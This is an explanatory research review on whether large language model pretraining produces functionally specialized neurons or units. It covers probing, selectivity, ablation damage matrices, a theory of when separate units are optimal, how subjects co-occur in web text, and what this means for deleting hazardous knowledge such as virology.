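# Whether large-scale language-model pretraining produces functionally specialized units

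## What is functional specialization, and why ask whether pretraining produces it?

A network is functionally specialized when particular groups of its units do particular jobs, so that removing one group harms one task or subject much more than the rest. The human brain has specialized regions, such as those for recognizing faces and understanding language. Some artificial networks also develop specialized groups of units without being designed to. It is less clear whether large language models do so during pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training. The answer could help researchers remove dangerous knowledge from a model while leaving the rest in place.

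### Pretraining and the parts of a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining it processes a huge corpus, much of it web text, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is

L = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms the loss comes in nats, and a rise of 0.69 nats means that the model now gives the right token, on (geometric) average, half the probability it gave before. After each batch of text, gradient descent shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers L.

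A language model's training loss does not refer to subjects or reward the model for keeping biology apart from law. It also has no penalty for activity, as Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. A brain, by contrast, uses energy for every active neuron, which is one traditional explanation of why brains specialize. If separate units appear in a language model, the explanation has to lie in the data, the architecture or the way gradient descent learns.

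Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token position carries a vector of numbers, and each layer adds to that vector. A layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier positions in the text. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position separately. It computes h = φ(W_in x) from the position's vector x, where φ is a simple nonlinear function, and outputs W_out h. Each entry of h is one neuron. Neuron j contributes h_j times its own column of W_out, so setting h_j to zero removes that contribution without changing the other neurons in the layer. *Decodable but Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) reports 250,880 neurons in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 458,752 in Mistral-7B.

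A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, in place of a single MLP, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Neurons, attention heads and experts all count as units here because a researcher can switch each one off separately.

Dividing a network into separate modules, such as experts, does not guarantee that they will specialize in different functions. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) built toy networks from two 25-neuron modules, gave each module its own handwritten digit to recognize, and reduced the number of connections between the modules. They specialized only weakly until almost all of those connections were removed.

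### Decodable, selective, removable

People who say that a model "has biology neurons" may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that information about a domain can be decoded from a model's activations. A domain is a class of text or tasks, such as Chinese, code or virology, though studies draw the lines differently. A researcher records the activations on texts from several domains and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the domain from the activations alone. If the probe works on new texts, the activations contain information about the domain. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how this method flourished between 2016 and 2019 and revealed many kinds of information in model activations. They urge caution about what can be concluded from finding that information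 is present.

A probe can succeed even when no neuron is specialized, because it reads every neuron at once and can add up thousands of faint differences. It can also pick up information that the model never uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example from vision models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the positions showing the objects, but replacing the activity there with activity from another image did not change the model's answer. In the middle layers, the same replacement changed the model's answers, though probes found little count information there.

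Something similar holds in a language model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe that distinguishes true from false in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into features, which are directions in the activations that a separate tool extracts. Deleting the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behavior flipped up to 27% of outputs. Deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

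A stronger claim is that some units are selective, meaning they respond mostly to one domain. Armstrong and colleagues measure this by dividing a neuron's average absolute activation on each domain by the sum of its averages over all domains. With four domains, a neuron with no preference scores 0.25 on each. One that averages 0.9 on Chinese and 0.2 on each of English, Spanish and code scores 0.9/1.5 = 0.6 on Chinese, their threshold for a strong preference. The opposite of a selective unit is one with mixed selectivity, which responds to several variables at once.

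Selectivity only describes a neuron's activity. The model may perform just as well without a selective neuron, because other neurons do the same work or because its contribution barely changes the output. Armstrong and colleagues cite an example in which one method identified "language-specific" neurons by how likely they were to be active in each language, but other researchers who intervened directly on those neurons found almost no language-specific effect.

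Functional specialization means that deleting the units for one domain makes the model lose that domain while keeping the others. Testing this requires ablation, which means switching off the chosen units or replacing their activity, and then measuring performance on every domain. It also requires a control, because switching off any 2% of a model's neurons does some harm. Armstrong and colleagues therefore subtract the damage caused by switching off a random group of the same size. They also leave out the most active 0.1% of neurons, because removing those hurts performance on everything.

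In practice, one of the three claims can hold when the others do not. Armstrong and colleagues sorted exam questions into four broad subject groups and tested three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. A probe could tell the groups apart more than 85% of the time, but none of the 939,008 neurons passed the selectivity threshold, and ablation revealed little that was specific to any one subject. When they ran the same procedure on English, Spanish, Chinese and code, they found selective neurons in every model, and deleting them damaged performance on the matching language or code and almost nothing else.

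Han and colleagues defined domains by type of thinking (language, formal reasoning, social reasoning, physical reasoning), used larger models, and chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of their average activity. They found substantial separation between the domains. So there is little point in asking whether language models specialize before specifying the domains and how units are chosen.

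### Reading a damage matrix

Researchers present the results of such ablations in a damage matrix, with a row for each group of units removed and a column for each domain tested. The matrix below uses invented numbers. Each number is the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, beyond the drop from removing a random group of the same size.

A specialized network might look like this:

| Units removed | Code | Biology | History |
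|---|---|---|---|
| "Code" units | 40 | 2 | 1 |
| "Biology" units | 1 | 35 | 3 |
| "History" units | 2 | 2 | 30 |

And an unspecialized one like this:

| Units removed | Code | Biology | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Code" units | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| "Biology" units | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| "History" units | 11 | 12 | 15 |

In the first network, the average is 35 points on the diagonal and 1.8 off it, a ratio of about 19 to 1. In the second, the averages are 14 and 11.7, a ratio of 1.2 to 1. Removing the chosen units in the second network lowers performance far more than removing random ones, but these units matter about equally for all the tasks. A matrix of zeros would also show no specialization, because the chosen units would matter no more than any others.

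The ratio is a convenient summary, but it can mislead. When the off-diagonal damage is close to zero, dividing by it gives a huge number that is a poor measure of how much the model lost. Some of the ratios in the hundreds that Armstrong and colleagues report for languages arise this way. Reading the entries themselves is safer. Armstrong and colleagues call the subject matrices flat, but these have ratios of up to 2.4, which is weak specialization rather than none.

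### Small networks that specialized unaided

Han and colleagues cite two precedents from networks far smaller than a language model. In the first, published in 2019, neuroscientists trained a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself at each time step, on 20 tasks modeled on animal experiments. Some tasks required responding toward a stimulus or directly away from it, and others required choosing between two stimuli or holding one in memory. The network had 256 recurrent units and learned all the tasks, which were interleaved during training. The researchers then measured how much each unit's response varied across stimuli in each task. Grouping units with similar profiles produced about 15 clusters.

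They then removed units to see which tasks suffered. Two of the tasks presented the same pair of signals and differed only in which signal the network had to attend to. One group of units served the first task, another served the second, and a third served both. Removing the first group made the network fail the first task but did not affect its performance on the other decision tasks. Removing the third group made it worse at all the decision tasks. Han and colleagues summarize the experiment as producing neurons that each engage in only one task. That slightly oversimplifies the result, because most clusters served a family of tasks that shared some step, so the network had separated something closer to processes than to tasks.

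The result also depended on the network's settings. The researchers trained 256 versions with different settings, and those that learned every task had anywhere from 2 to 30 clusters. The neurons' activation function mattered most. More than 80% of networks whose neurons had no upper limit on their activity formed more than five clusters, while about 80% of those whose neurons' activity levels off formed only two, the minimum the method could return. The researchers could not explain why. Units were also less specialized when the network learned the tasks one after another, with a technique that protects earlier learning.

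The second precedent comes from vision. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) first showed that networks trained to recognize objects do poorly on faces, and that networks trained on faces do poorly on objects. They then trained networks on both tasks, and these networks developed separate systems for faces and objects. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees. The split was partial. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early steps used general visual machinery, and only the final stages relied on parts dedicated to faces. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the paper's authors, stressed in that article that the team had built nothing specific to faces into the network.

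More recent work makes specialization look less automatic. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained small networks on five arithmetic rules at once. With ordinary training, the connections that mattered for each rule were spread widely. When the researchers added a penalty that drives unneeded connections to zero, compact subnetworks for single rules formed, mainly in the deeper layers, while the early layers stayed shared. A similar penalty had made little difference to the number of clusters in the 2019 recurrent networks. The results need not conflict, because the 2019 team measured the activity of units and the 2026 team measured the importance of single connections.

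Findings from these networks may also not apply to language models, because the networks were trained on clearly separated tasks. The recurrent network received a signal identifying the task on every trial, and the vision networks had two plainly different tasks. Web text has no such signal, and predicting a single paragraph may require grammar, arithmetic and biology together.

### Three conditions

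Experiments on small networks suggest three conditions for specialization. First, the tasks must vary separately in the data. When Béna and Goodman made their two digits more likely to match, so that one revealed much about the other, the modules stopped specializing. Second, capacity must be scarce. In networks where both modules received both digits, specialization appeared at about the size where one module could no longer recognize the two digits alone. Scarcity may also work against specialization by producing superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap. Third, learning must reshape the network's internal representations. This happens in the rich regime, where hidden features adapt to the structure of the data. In the lazy regime, the network fits its data through small changes in its weights and its hidden features stay close to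 their random starting point, so its units have little chance to take on separate jobs. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) compares the two regimes to a material that stretches under a small force with its atomic structure intact but changes structure under a large one. These three conditions come from toy settings, and showing whether pretraining on web text meets them requires separate evidence.

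### What hangs on the answer

Suppose a developer wants a model that is excellent at biology but can't help anyone make a virus more dangerous. Biology is the retain domain, or the knowledge to keep, and the hazardous part of virology is the forget domain. If pretraining produced units specialized for the forget domain, the developer could train on everything, locate those units by ablation and delete them before release. This method would work on a finished model, and the developer could keep an intact copy for vetted laboratories.

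Hazardous knowledge may depend on mostly the same units as harmless knowledge. Dangerous virology rests on ordinary molecular biology, and writing an exploit takes the same understanding of memory and code as fixing a bug. In that case, the row for "virology" units in a damage matrix might show damage of 3 to code, 29 to biology and 34 to virology, and deleting those units would ruin the model for the biologists it was meant to serve. Finding separate units for Chinese and English would give little reason to expect the same for hazardous knowledge, which is a small part of one subject and is written in the same language as the rest of it.

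A developer who cannot delete hazardous knowledge from a trained model has to act earlier. Data filtering removes hazardous text from the corpus before training, but someone has to find that text first. Gradient routing controls which parameters each piece of training data may update, so that the hazardous knowledge collects in parameters chosen in advance. Both methods require the developer to decide what counts as hazardous before pretraining, the most expensive stage of building the model, and a mistake may mean paying for that stage again. Deleting the knowledge after training would be far cheaper, provided that the model has units specialized for it and that a little further training does not bring it back.

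## How must two subjects vary in the data for separate units to be the better solution?

Work on small networks suggests that specialization depends on how tasks vary in the data. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives exactly when the most efficient code for several variables gives each one its own neurons and when it mixes them. An earlier version of the theory, in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022), covered only statistically independent variables. Subjects in text are rarely independent. For example, a document about vaccines is more likely than most to mention immunology. The newer theory shows that correlation matters less than range, meaning which combinations of values occur at all.

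### Why a mixed neuron can cost more

The theory concerns a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes a list of variables s as neuron activities z and then recovers s exactly:

z = W_in s + b_in,  s = W_out z + b_out,  z ≥ 0

The W's are weights and the b's are biases, which are constants added to the result. Activities can't be negative, just as a brain cell can't fire fewer than zero times a second. Many networks satisfy these equations, and the theory picks out the one with the lowest energy cost:

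⟨‖z‖²⟩ + λ(‖W_in‖² + ‖W_out‖²)

The angle brackets mean an average over the data. The first term penalizes activity, the second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose one neuron responds to two variables, so that z = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + b. The bias b has to be just large enough to keep z from going negative, so it equals minus the lowest value that w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ takes in the data. The alternative is two neurons, one per variable, with biases b₁ and b₂ set in the same way. If the variables are uncorrelated and average zero, the two designs differ in activity cost only through their biases. The mixed neuron is cheaper when

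b² < b₁² + b₂²

If both variables run from −1 to 1 and both weights are 1, two separate neurons need a bias of 1 each, and their squared biases sum to 2. If both variables are −1 in even one data point, a mixed neuron needs a bias of 2, whose square is 4, so separate neurons are better. If the lowest sum in the data is instead −1.2, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.2, whose square is 1.44, so mixing is better. In general, when the two variables reach their minima together, the mixed neuron's bias equals the sum of the separate biases, b₁ + b₂, and its square exceeds b₁² + b₂² by 2b₁b₂.

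### The general condition

Their main theorem allows correlated variables, and any number of them. Write s̄ for a variable minus its average, and w for a recipe that mixes the variables in some proportion. The cheapest network uses separate neurons if, for every w that mixes at least two variables,

(min w·s̄)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨s̄ⱼs̄ₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ min s̄ⱼ)²

On the left are the squared bias of the mixed neuron and a correction for how the variables move together. On the right are the squared biases of the separate neurons. If the inequality is reversed for a single recipe, the cheapest network mixes at least some of its variables. (The formula assumes that each variable's minimum is no further from its average than its maximum is, which is true of any subject absent from most documents.)

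λ does not appear in the condition. Dorrell and colleagues prove that, for a given strength of encoding, the weight cost is lowest when the variables' patterns of activity across the neurons are at right angles. Separate neurons always meet that requirement, so the activity cost decides the matter.

A simpler test is sufficient but not necessary. Separate neurons are the better solution whenever every pair of variables reaches all four combinations of its extremes, so that a plot of one against the other has data in every corner of the rectangle. In one simulation, deleting a single corner point turned a separate code into a mixed one. Across many simulated datasets, the inequality predicted which would produce mixed codes, while a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

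### Three ways for two subjects to co-occur

In this illustrative example, which is not from Dorrell and colleagues, two subjects are each absent (0) or present (1) in a document. The correction term for two variables is 2w₁w₂ times their covariance. Here, the covariance is the fraction of documents containing both subjects minus the product of the fractions containing each subject.

| Pattern in the data | Recipe w | Squared bias | Correction | Left side | Right side | Cheaper code |
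|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Each in 20% of documents, never together | (1, 1) | 0.16 | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | Tie |
| (b) Each in 20%, together in 5% | (1, 1) | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.08 | Separate |
| (c) One in 20%, the other in 5% and only alongside it | (1, −1) | 0.0225 | −0.08 | −0.0575 | 0.0425 | Mixed |

Comparing average squared activity gives the same results more directly. In case (b), a neuron that adds the two subjects has an activity of 2 in a document containing both, so its squared activity is 4. Two separate neurons would each have an activity of 1, so their squared activities would total 2. Because all four combinations of the subjects occur, no other recipe gives a lower average than separate neurons either. The subjects are slightly correlated here, since independent subjects would appear together in only 4% of documents, but this does not change the result.

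In case (a), the combination that would require extra activity from a shared neuron never occurs, so a shared neuron uses exactly as much activity as two separate ones, and the weight penalty determines which solution is better. A neuron that both subjects excite makes their activity patterns overlap, and the weight penalty is lowest when the patterns are at right angles, so separate neurons are slightly better.

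Case (c) resembles a hazardous specialty within its parent science. For example, the 20% subject might be biology and the 5% subject a part of virology that never appears without it. A neuron computing "biology minus virology" is silent when both are present and never goes negative, because virology never appears alone. Together with a virology neuron, it has an average activity penalty of 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, compared with 0.25 for one neuron per subject. The weight penalty discourages complete subtraction, so the biology neuron with the lowest total penalty would probably be less active in virology documents but not silent.

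This kind of mixing would not necessarily prevent deletion. The virology neuron now also carries some of the biology signal, so deleting it would remove virology and damage ordinary biology in virology documents, but not in other biology documents. A neuron that both subjects excite would be worse for a developer, because deleting it would damage biology in all biology documents. With the recipe (1, 1), the two sides in case (c) are 0.1425 and 0.0425, so the theory does not favor that kind of neuron here.

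Research on sparse autoencoders, which break a trained network's activity into many rarely active features, has found the same pattern. Their training explicitly penalizes both activity and imperfect reconstruction. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) built toy data in which one feature occurred 25% of the time and another 5%. When the features were independent, the autoencoder recovered both perfectly. When the rarer feature appeared only alongside the more common one, the rarer feature's unit came to represent both features in those cases, and the more common feature's own unit stayed off.

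Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, explains this with a condition similar to the range condition. In an optimal solution, no feature can be active only when another one is. A "labrador" feature that is active only when a "dog" feature is active is therefore unstable, and the autoencoder replaces the pair with features that are never active together. Dorrell tested the condition on an autoencoder trained on the activity of GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found no violations among 14 million pairs of features. This supports the reasoning behind case (c), but the evidence is about the autoencoder. The language model's own neurons are subject to different penalties and may not follow the same pattern.

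### Corner-cutting in nonlinear networks

The theorem applies to linear networks, so Dorrell and colleagues also tested whether its predictions hold in nonlinear ones. In their simplest test, which used images with one lit pixel, they trained a network with 25 hidden neurons to identify which of nine regions contained the pixel ("where") and which of nine positions it occupied within that region ("what"). The neurons used ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero, and training penalized both activity and weights. When every combination of region and position was equally common, separate groups of neurons formed for "what" and "where". Without the penalties and with negative activity allowed, the neurons responded to both.

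When the researchers removed combinations from one corner of the "what" and "where" table, neurons mixed the two variables, although removing a single combination was not enough. Removing combinations along the diagonals did not cause mixing. Duplicating some combinations correlated the variables but left every corner occupied. This caused less mixing than cutting a corner, even when both changes created the same amount of statistical dependence. The same ranking appeared in a nonlinear autoencoder with three variables and in an image model that had to encode six properties of rendered scenes.

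Two experiments with recurrent networks suggest how common the corner cases have to be. In one, a network tracked its position in a simulated room and its displacement from a reward. The reward could be anywhere in some rooms, but was always in one of two places in others. As the share of rooms with fixed reward locations grew, position and reward became more correlated, but the network kept separate neurons for them until every room had fixed locations. In the other experiment, making the corner cases rarer gradually eroded the separation, though more slowly than removing them entirely. A specialty might therefore get separate units if only some documents cover it without its parent science, but very few such documents may not be enough.

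In a further simulation, a network that tracked three objects with correlated positions developed separate neurons for each object. An analyst who knew about only two of the objects would have concluded that the third object's neurons responded to a mixture of those two. Researchers measuring specialization in a language model could likewise mistake specialized units for mixed ones if their list of subjects leaves out the variable those units respond to.

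### Which of the assumptions hold in pretraining

The theory favors single neurons only if their activity cannot be negative. If it could, a network could spread each variable across all its neurons by rotating the whole pattern of activity, and the quantity the theory minimizes would stay the same. ReLU prevents negative values, but many recent language models have replaced it with smoother functions such as SiLU, as *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) notes. SiLU lets small negative values through, and most of these models also multiply the result by a second number that can be positive or negative. Their neurons can therefore have negative activity, so pretraining only partly meets the theory's assumption.

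In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) compared recurrent networks whose activity was always positive with networks whose activity could have either sign. They trained both types on 11 tasks from the 2019 experiment and examined two that require different computations (responding away from a stimulus and choosing between two stimuli). They scored how cleanly each deletion damaged one task and spared the other. Deleting neurons scored 0.59 in the always-positive networks and 0.00 in the others. In those other networks, deleting directions (weighted combinations of neurons) scored 0.37 to 0.47, so the tasks were partly separate even though deleting individual neurons did not reveal this. The difference in sign may not fully explain the result, because activity in the second type of network also levels off at high values.

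Pretraining's usual loss doesn't penalize activity, so developers who want very sparse activity have to add a penalty. Even without one, earlier studies cited by Cetin and colleagues found that few neurons in a language model are active for any given token. Cetin and colleagues went back to ReLU, added a mild penalty and got more than 99% of activities to zero with negligible loss of performance. In *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026), however, the penalty alone produced little sparsity and harmed performance more than combining it with a change of activation function did. ReLU probably explains much of the difference. Neither result shows that neurons specialize by subject. Both studies also penalized the size of activities rather than their squares, and Dorrell and colleagues show that a mixed code can then incur exactly the same penalty as a separate one, even when every corner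 is occupied.

The weight cost has a counterpart in pretraining, weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) describe a strength of 0.1 as the usual default and say that weight decay's main role in modern pretraining is to keep training stable. They also found that stronger decay makes categories easier for a simple classifier to separate. But in the theory, a low weight cost requires only that subjects' patterns be at right angles. Patterns spread over every neuron can meet that requirement, so weight decay alone would be a reason to expect separate directions but not separate units.

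The theory also assumes that there are more neurons than variables. Language models have far more neurons than there are academic subjects, but they also have to represent names, grammatical roles, facts and much else. If all these variables outnumber the neurons, the model may have to store them in superposition.

Another simplification is that each variable reaches the network as a separate input. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) drops this assumption by letting the input patterns of different variables overlap, as the vocabularies of biology and virology do. The weight cost then pushes the variables' codes to overlap too. Applying the paper's revised condition to the invented example changes some of the results. Overlap is 0 when two input patterns are at right angles and 1 when they are identical. In case (a), where the two solutions had tied, any positive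 overlap makes mixing better. In case (b), mixing is better once the overlap exceeds 0.25, even though every combination of the subjects occurs. In case (c), mixing remains better except possibly at one exact value of overlap. When the weight cost is small, however, an overlap above about 0.5 replaces the subtracting neuron with one that both subjects excite, the kind that makes deletion harmful. Shared vocabulary could therefore undo much of the benefit of subjects that vary separately.

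Finally, the theory assumes perfect reconstruction, but no language model predicts text perfectly. This matters most for rare exceptions. With perfect reconstruction, one document containing virology without biology would be enough to make separate neurons the better solution in case (c). If some error is allowed, the model may get that document wrong instead. Dorrell and colleagues showed this with four data points at the corners of a square, one of which had a probability of only 1%. The code was separate when errors were heavily penalized and mixed when they were lightly penalized.

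A rough calculation for case (c) shows how large the effect could be. Suppose one document in 100,000 covers virology without biology. Complete subtraction reduces the activity penalty by an average of 0.05 units per document. With ReLU, its only error is to indicate biology in that rare document. Ignoring the weight penalty, subtraction remains the better solution unless the penalty for the error is more than 5,000 times the penalty for one unit of activity. For a language model, then, how often a specialty appears without its parent science matters, as well as whether it ever does.

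## How separately do subjects vary in web text?

Whether the range condition favors separate units depends on which combinations of subjects occur in the corpus and how often. We can't determine this from a single measurement of web text, partly because a "subject" can be the topic of a page, the content of one passage, or a skill that helps predict the next word. Two subjects can look well separated under one of these definitions and closely linked under another.

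### Pages

Much pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has no subject labels. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebOrganizer, which labels every page with one of 24 topics, such as Health or Science & Technology, and one of 24 formats, such as Tutorial or Academic Writing. The researchers drew the categories from existing web directories and revised them after checking how a large language model applied them to sample pages. Running that model on a whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they trained small classifiers to imitate it and used those to label 200 billion tokens.

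To see how much topic and format overlap, they computed the normalized mutual information:

NMI(T; F) = 2 I(T; F) / (H(T) + H(F))

H(T) is the entropy of the topic labels, or how uncertain a page's topic is before seeing the page, and H(F) is the same for format. I(T; F) is the mutual information, or how much knowing one label reduces uncertainty about the other. The ratio is 0 if topic and format are independent and 1 if each determines the other, and it was about 0.10. A few pairs, such as Software Development and Documentation, occur together more often than expected by chance, but most combine at close to the chance rate.

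This figure compares topic with format, so it doesn't show whether pages about health also tend to discuss law. WebOrganizer's labels can't show this either, because each page gets exactly one topic. A page about drug patents has to count as either health or law. Applying the range condition to these labels would put every pair of subjects in case (a) of the earlier invented example, where two subjects never appear together, simply because each page has only one label. Wettig and colleagues leave assigning several topics to a page for future work.

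They do provide some evidence that subject is a major way pages differ. They grouped pages automatically by the similarity of their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the text. The groups matched the topic labels much better (an NMI of 0.46) than the format labels (0.13), and using 576 groups instead of 24 barely changed this. This is a good reason to expect that a page's topic can be decoded from a model's activations, but it provides little information about which topics appear together on a page.

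*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, comes closer. It describes a dataset of 23.6 billion web documents with subject labels modeled on the Dewey Decimal System, in which 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. A document can have both a primary and a secondary subject, so researchers could use the dataset to count how often two subjects appear in the same document. The average normalized mutual information it reports, between about 0.08 and 0.09, doesn't measure this either, because it compares pairs of different properties, such as subject, document type and reasoning depth, and uses only the primary labels.

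Mathematics seems to appear often on web pages about other subjects. Essential AI applied its subject labels to FineMath 3+, a collection of web pages that a classifier had selected for their mathematical content. Only 61.9% of the pages had mathematics as their primary or secondary subject. Physics, economics and applied physics were common among the rest. Some of these pages may be mislabelled. But about 98% of pages from a hand-checked list of mathematics sites received the mathematics label, so many of the FineMath pages without it probably use mathematics to discuss physics or economics.

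For broad subjects such as mathematics and economics, web text almost certainly includes pages about only the first, only the second, both, and neither. In a corpus of 23.6 billion documents, even a combination found in one page per million occurs 23,600 times. A hazardous specialty is harder to separate from its broader subject. For example, it is hard to write about making a virus more dangerous without writing about biology.

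A low NMI between two subjects would not rule out this problem. Suppose, in another invented example, that biology appears in 20% of documents and a hazardous specialty in 0.1%, always alongside biology. Their NMI is only about 0.006, far below the figure for topic and format. Yet the specialty never appears without biology, so one corner of the range is empty, as in case (c), where the theory favors mixing. The NMI is low because such a rare subject gives almost no information about most documents. Researchers who want to apply the range condition therefore need to count how often each combination occurs, including the specialty alone.

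### Passages within pages

A label for a whole page also hides what is inside it. One example is the training data for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The developers collected 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages by following links that Reddit users had rated well, and they deliberately removed pages that weren't in English. Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that a language detector then found only 10 megabytes of French, or one part in 4,000.

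GPT-2 nevertheless learned some French. The researchers gave it a few pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a new sentence to translate. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, which beat several earlier systems trained without translated examples but was far below the 33.5 scored by the best system of that kind. Radford and colleagues credit the higher score to how well GPT-2 already modeled English.

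Samples from the training data suggest that the French came from English pages. These pages quoted a politician's post in French, compared "perfume" with "parfum", or gave a French phrase about patents. Many of the quotations came with a translation.

Other supposedly English corpora also contain text in other languages. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, estimated that six of them contained between 300,000 and 406 million foreign tokens each. Most of the foreign lines they checked by hand were entirely in another language, and the next most common type mixed English with another language. RoBERTa's performance in a language correlated fairly strongly with how much of that language was in its training data. The correlation was weaker for two other models they tested, which the researchers attribute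 partly to how those models split foreign text into tokens.

Technical knowledge is scattered through ordinary pages too. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, cite the GPT-2 case as evidence that models can learn from short passages inside documents. They use medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Their randomly chosen sample pages include one on indoor farming that mentions E. coli and salmonella, and one on genetically modified crops that discusses a hepatitis B vaccine. Even a single word, such as "virus", may belong to virology or to computer security. They therefore filter individual tokens as well as whole documents.

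The range condition's prediction can also depend on the scale. In GPT-2's data, French appeared almost only on English pages. Counting by page therefore gives case (c), in which the most efficient code mixes the two languages. But any given word is usually either French or English, so counting by token comes closer to case (a), a near tie that slightly favors separate units. The token is the more relevant scale for an MLP neuron, which works on one position at a time, although attention heads also bring in information from earlier text.

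Counting by token would help less with virology, because predicting a single token in a sentence about how a virus enters a cell may require knowledge of both virology and biology.

### Do subjects have to meet in order to share?

The range condition concerns how subjects combine in the data, but experiments with languages suggest that subjects that never share a page can still have something in common inside the model. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on English and one other language (French, German or Spanish). Documents containing both languages made up about 2% of the data. Removing them cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU. Adding back only the documents that contained translations, about a seventh of those removed, restored the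 score to 20.2. Adding back only the documents that mixed the languages without translating, which were five times as common, raised it to just 12.4.

Other abilities depended much less on documents that mixed languages. Without those documents, scores fell by about 10% on questions whose answers were in a passage in another language, and by at most 4% on tests of understanding and reasoning. The small drop on the reasoning tests is weak evidence of sharing, because a model could learn to reason separately in each language. The question-answering result is stronger evidence, as is the finding that removing the mixed documents disrupted the match between the model's representations of individual words across languages but mostly preserved the match for whole sentences. The filter checked text sentence by sentence, so some foreign words may have remained. Still, the models seem to have connected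 the two languages largely through what the texts had in common.

Experiments that deliberately mixed languages in training text have had different results. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, trained small models on text that switched among English, Dutch and Chinese. The models represented a passage and its translation more similarly as a result, even after further training on text in one language at a time. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), researchers randomly swapped English and Arabic words in between 1% and 60% of eligible documents, and none of the rates tested led to knowledge being shared between the languages. Both results may hold, because a model can represent two sentences similarly without being able to use a fact learned in one language when answering in the other.

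### Shared skills

If a model can use the same machinery for subjects that don't appear on the same pages, counting shared pages will miss some of what connects them. Another approach is to test whether training on one subject helps with another. Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) studied this in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, using 52 open models with 70 million to 20 billion parameters. They sorted each model's training data into eight domains (books, code, encyclopedias, legal text, mathematics, questions and answers, science, and general web text) and compared the models on 11 benchmarks.

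They started from a standard scaling law, which predicts loss from a model's number of parameters N and number of training tokens D:

L = L∞ + A/N^α + B/D^β

L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. This formula treats all tokens as equally useful. Hamidieh and colleagues added a coefficient γ for each pair of domain and benchmark. A positive γ means that the domain's tokens reduce the loss on that benchmark faster than the standard law predicts, while a negative γ means they reduce it more slowly, which the researchers call interference.

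On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, γ was +0.47 for code, +1.34 for mathematics, −0.90 for books and −0.69 for encyclopedias. The law with these coefficients explained 92% of the variation on HumanEval among models left out of the fitting, compared with 41% for the standard law.

The researchers then added a coefficient σ for each pair of domains, to capture benefits that appear only when both are present. For benchmark j, it changes the effective amount of training data:

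log D_eff = log D + Σ (γⱼₖ + γⱼₘ) σₖₘ sₖₘ

The sum runs over all pairs of domains k and m. The term sₖₘ is roughly the logarithm of the smaller domain's token count, and is zero if either domain is absent. A positive σ therefore acts like extra data on benchmarks where the two domains' γ values have a positive sum.

The largest values were +2.55 for code with science, +2.40 for code with mathematics, and +2.39 for question-and-answer text with general web text. The clearest negative pair was mathematics with books. The signs and ranking are easier to interpret than the sizes, because the effect of σ also depends on the γ values and the amount of data. A σ of +2.55, for example, doesn't mean that the data counts 2.55 times.

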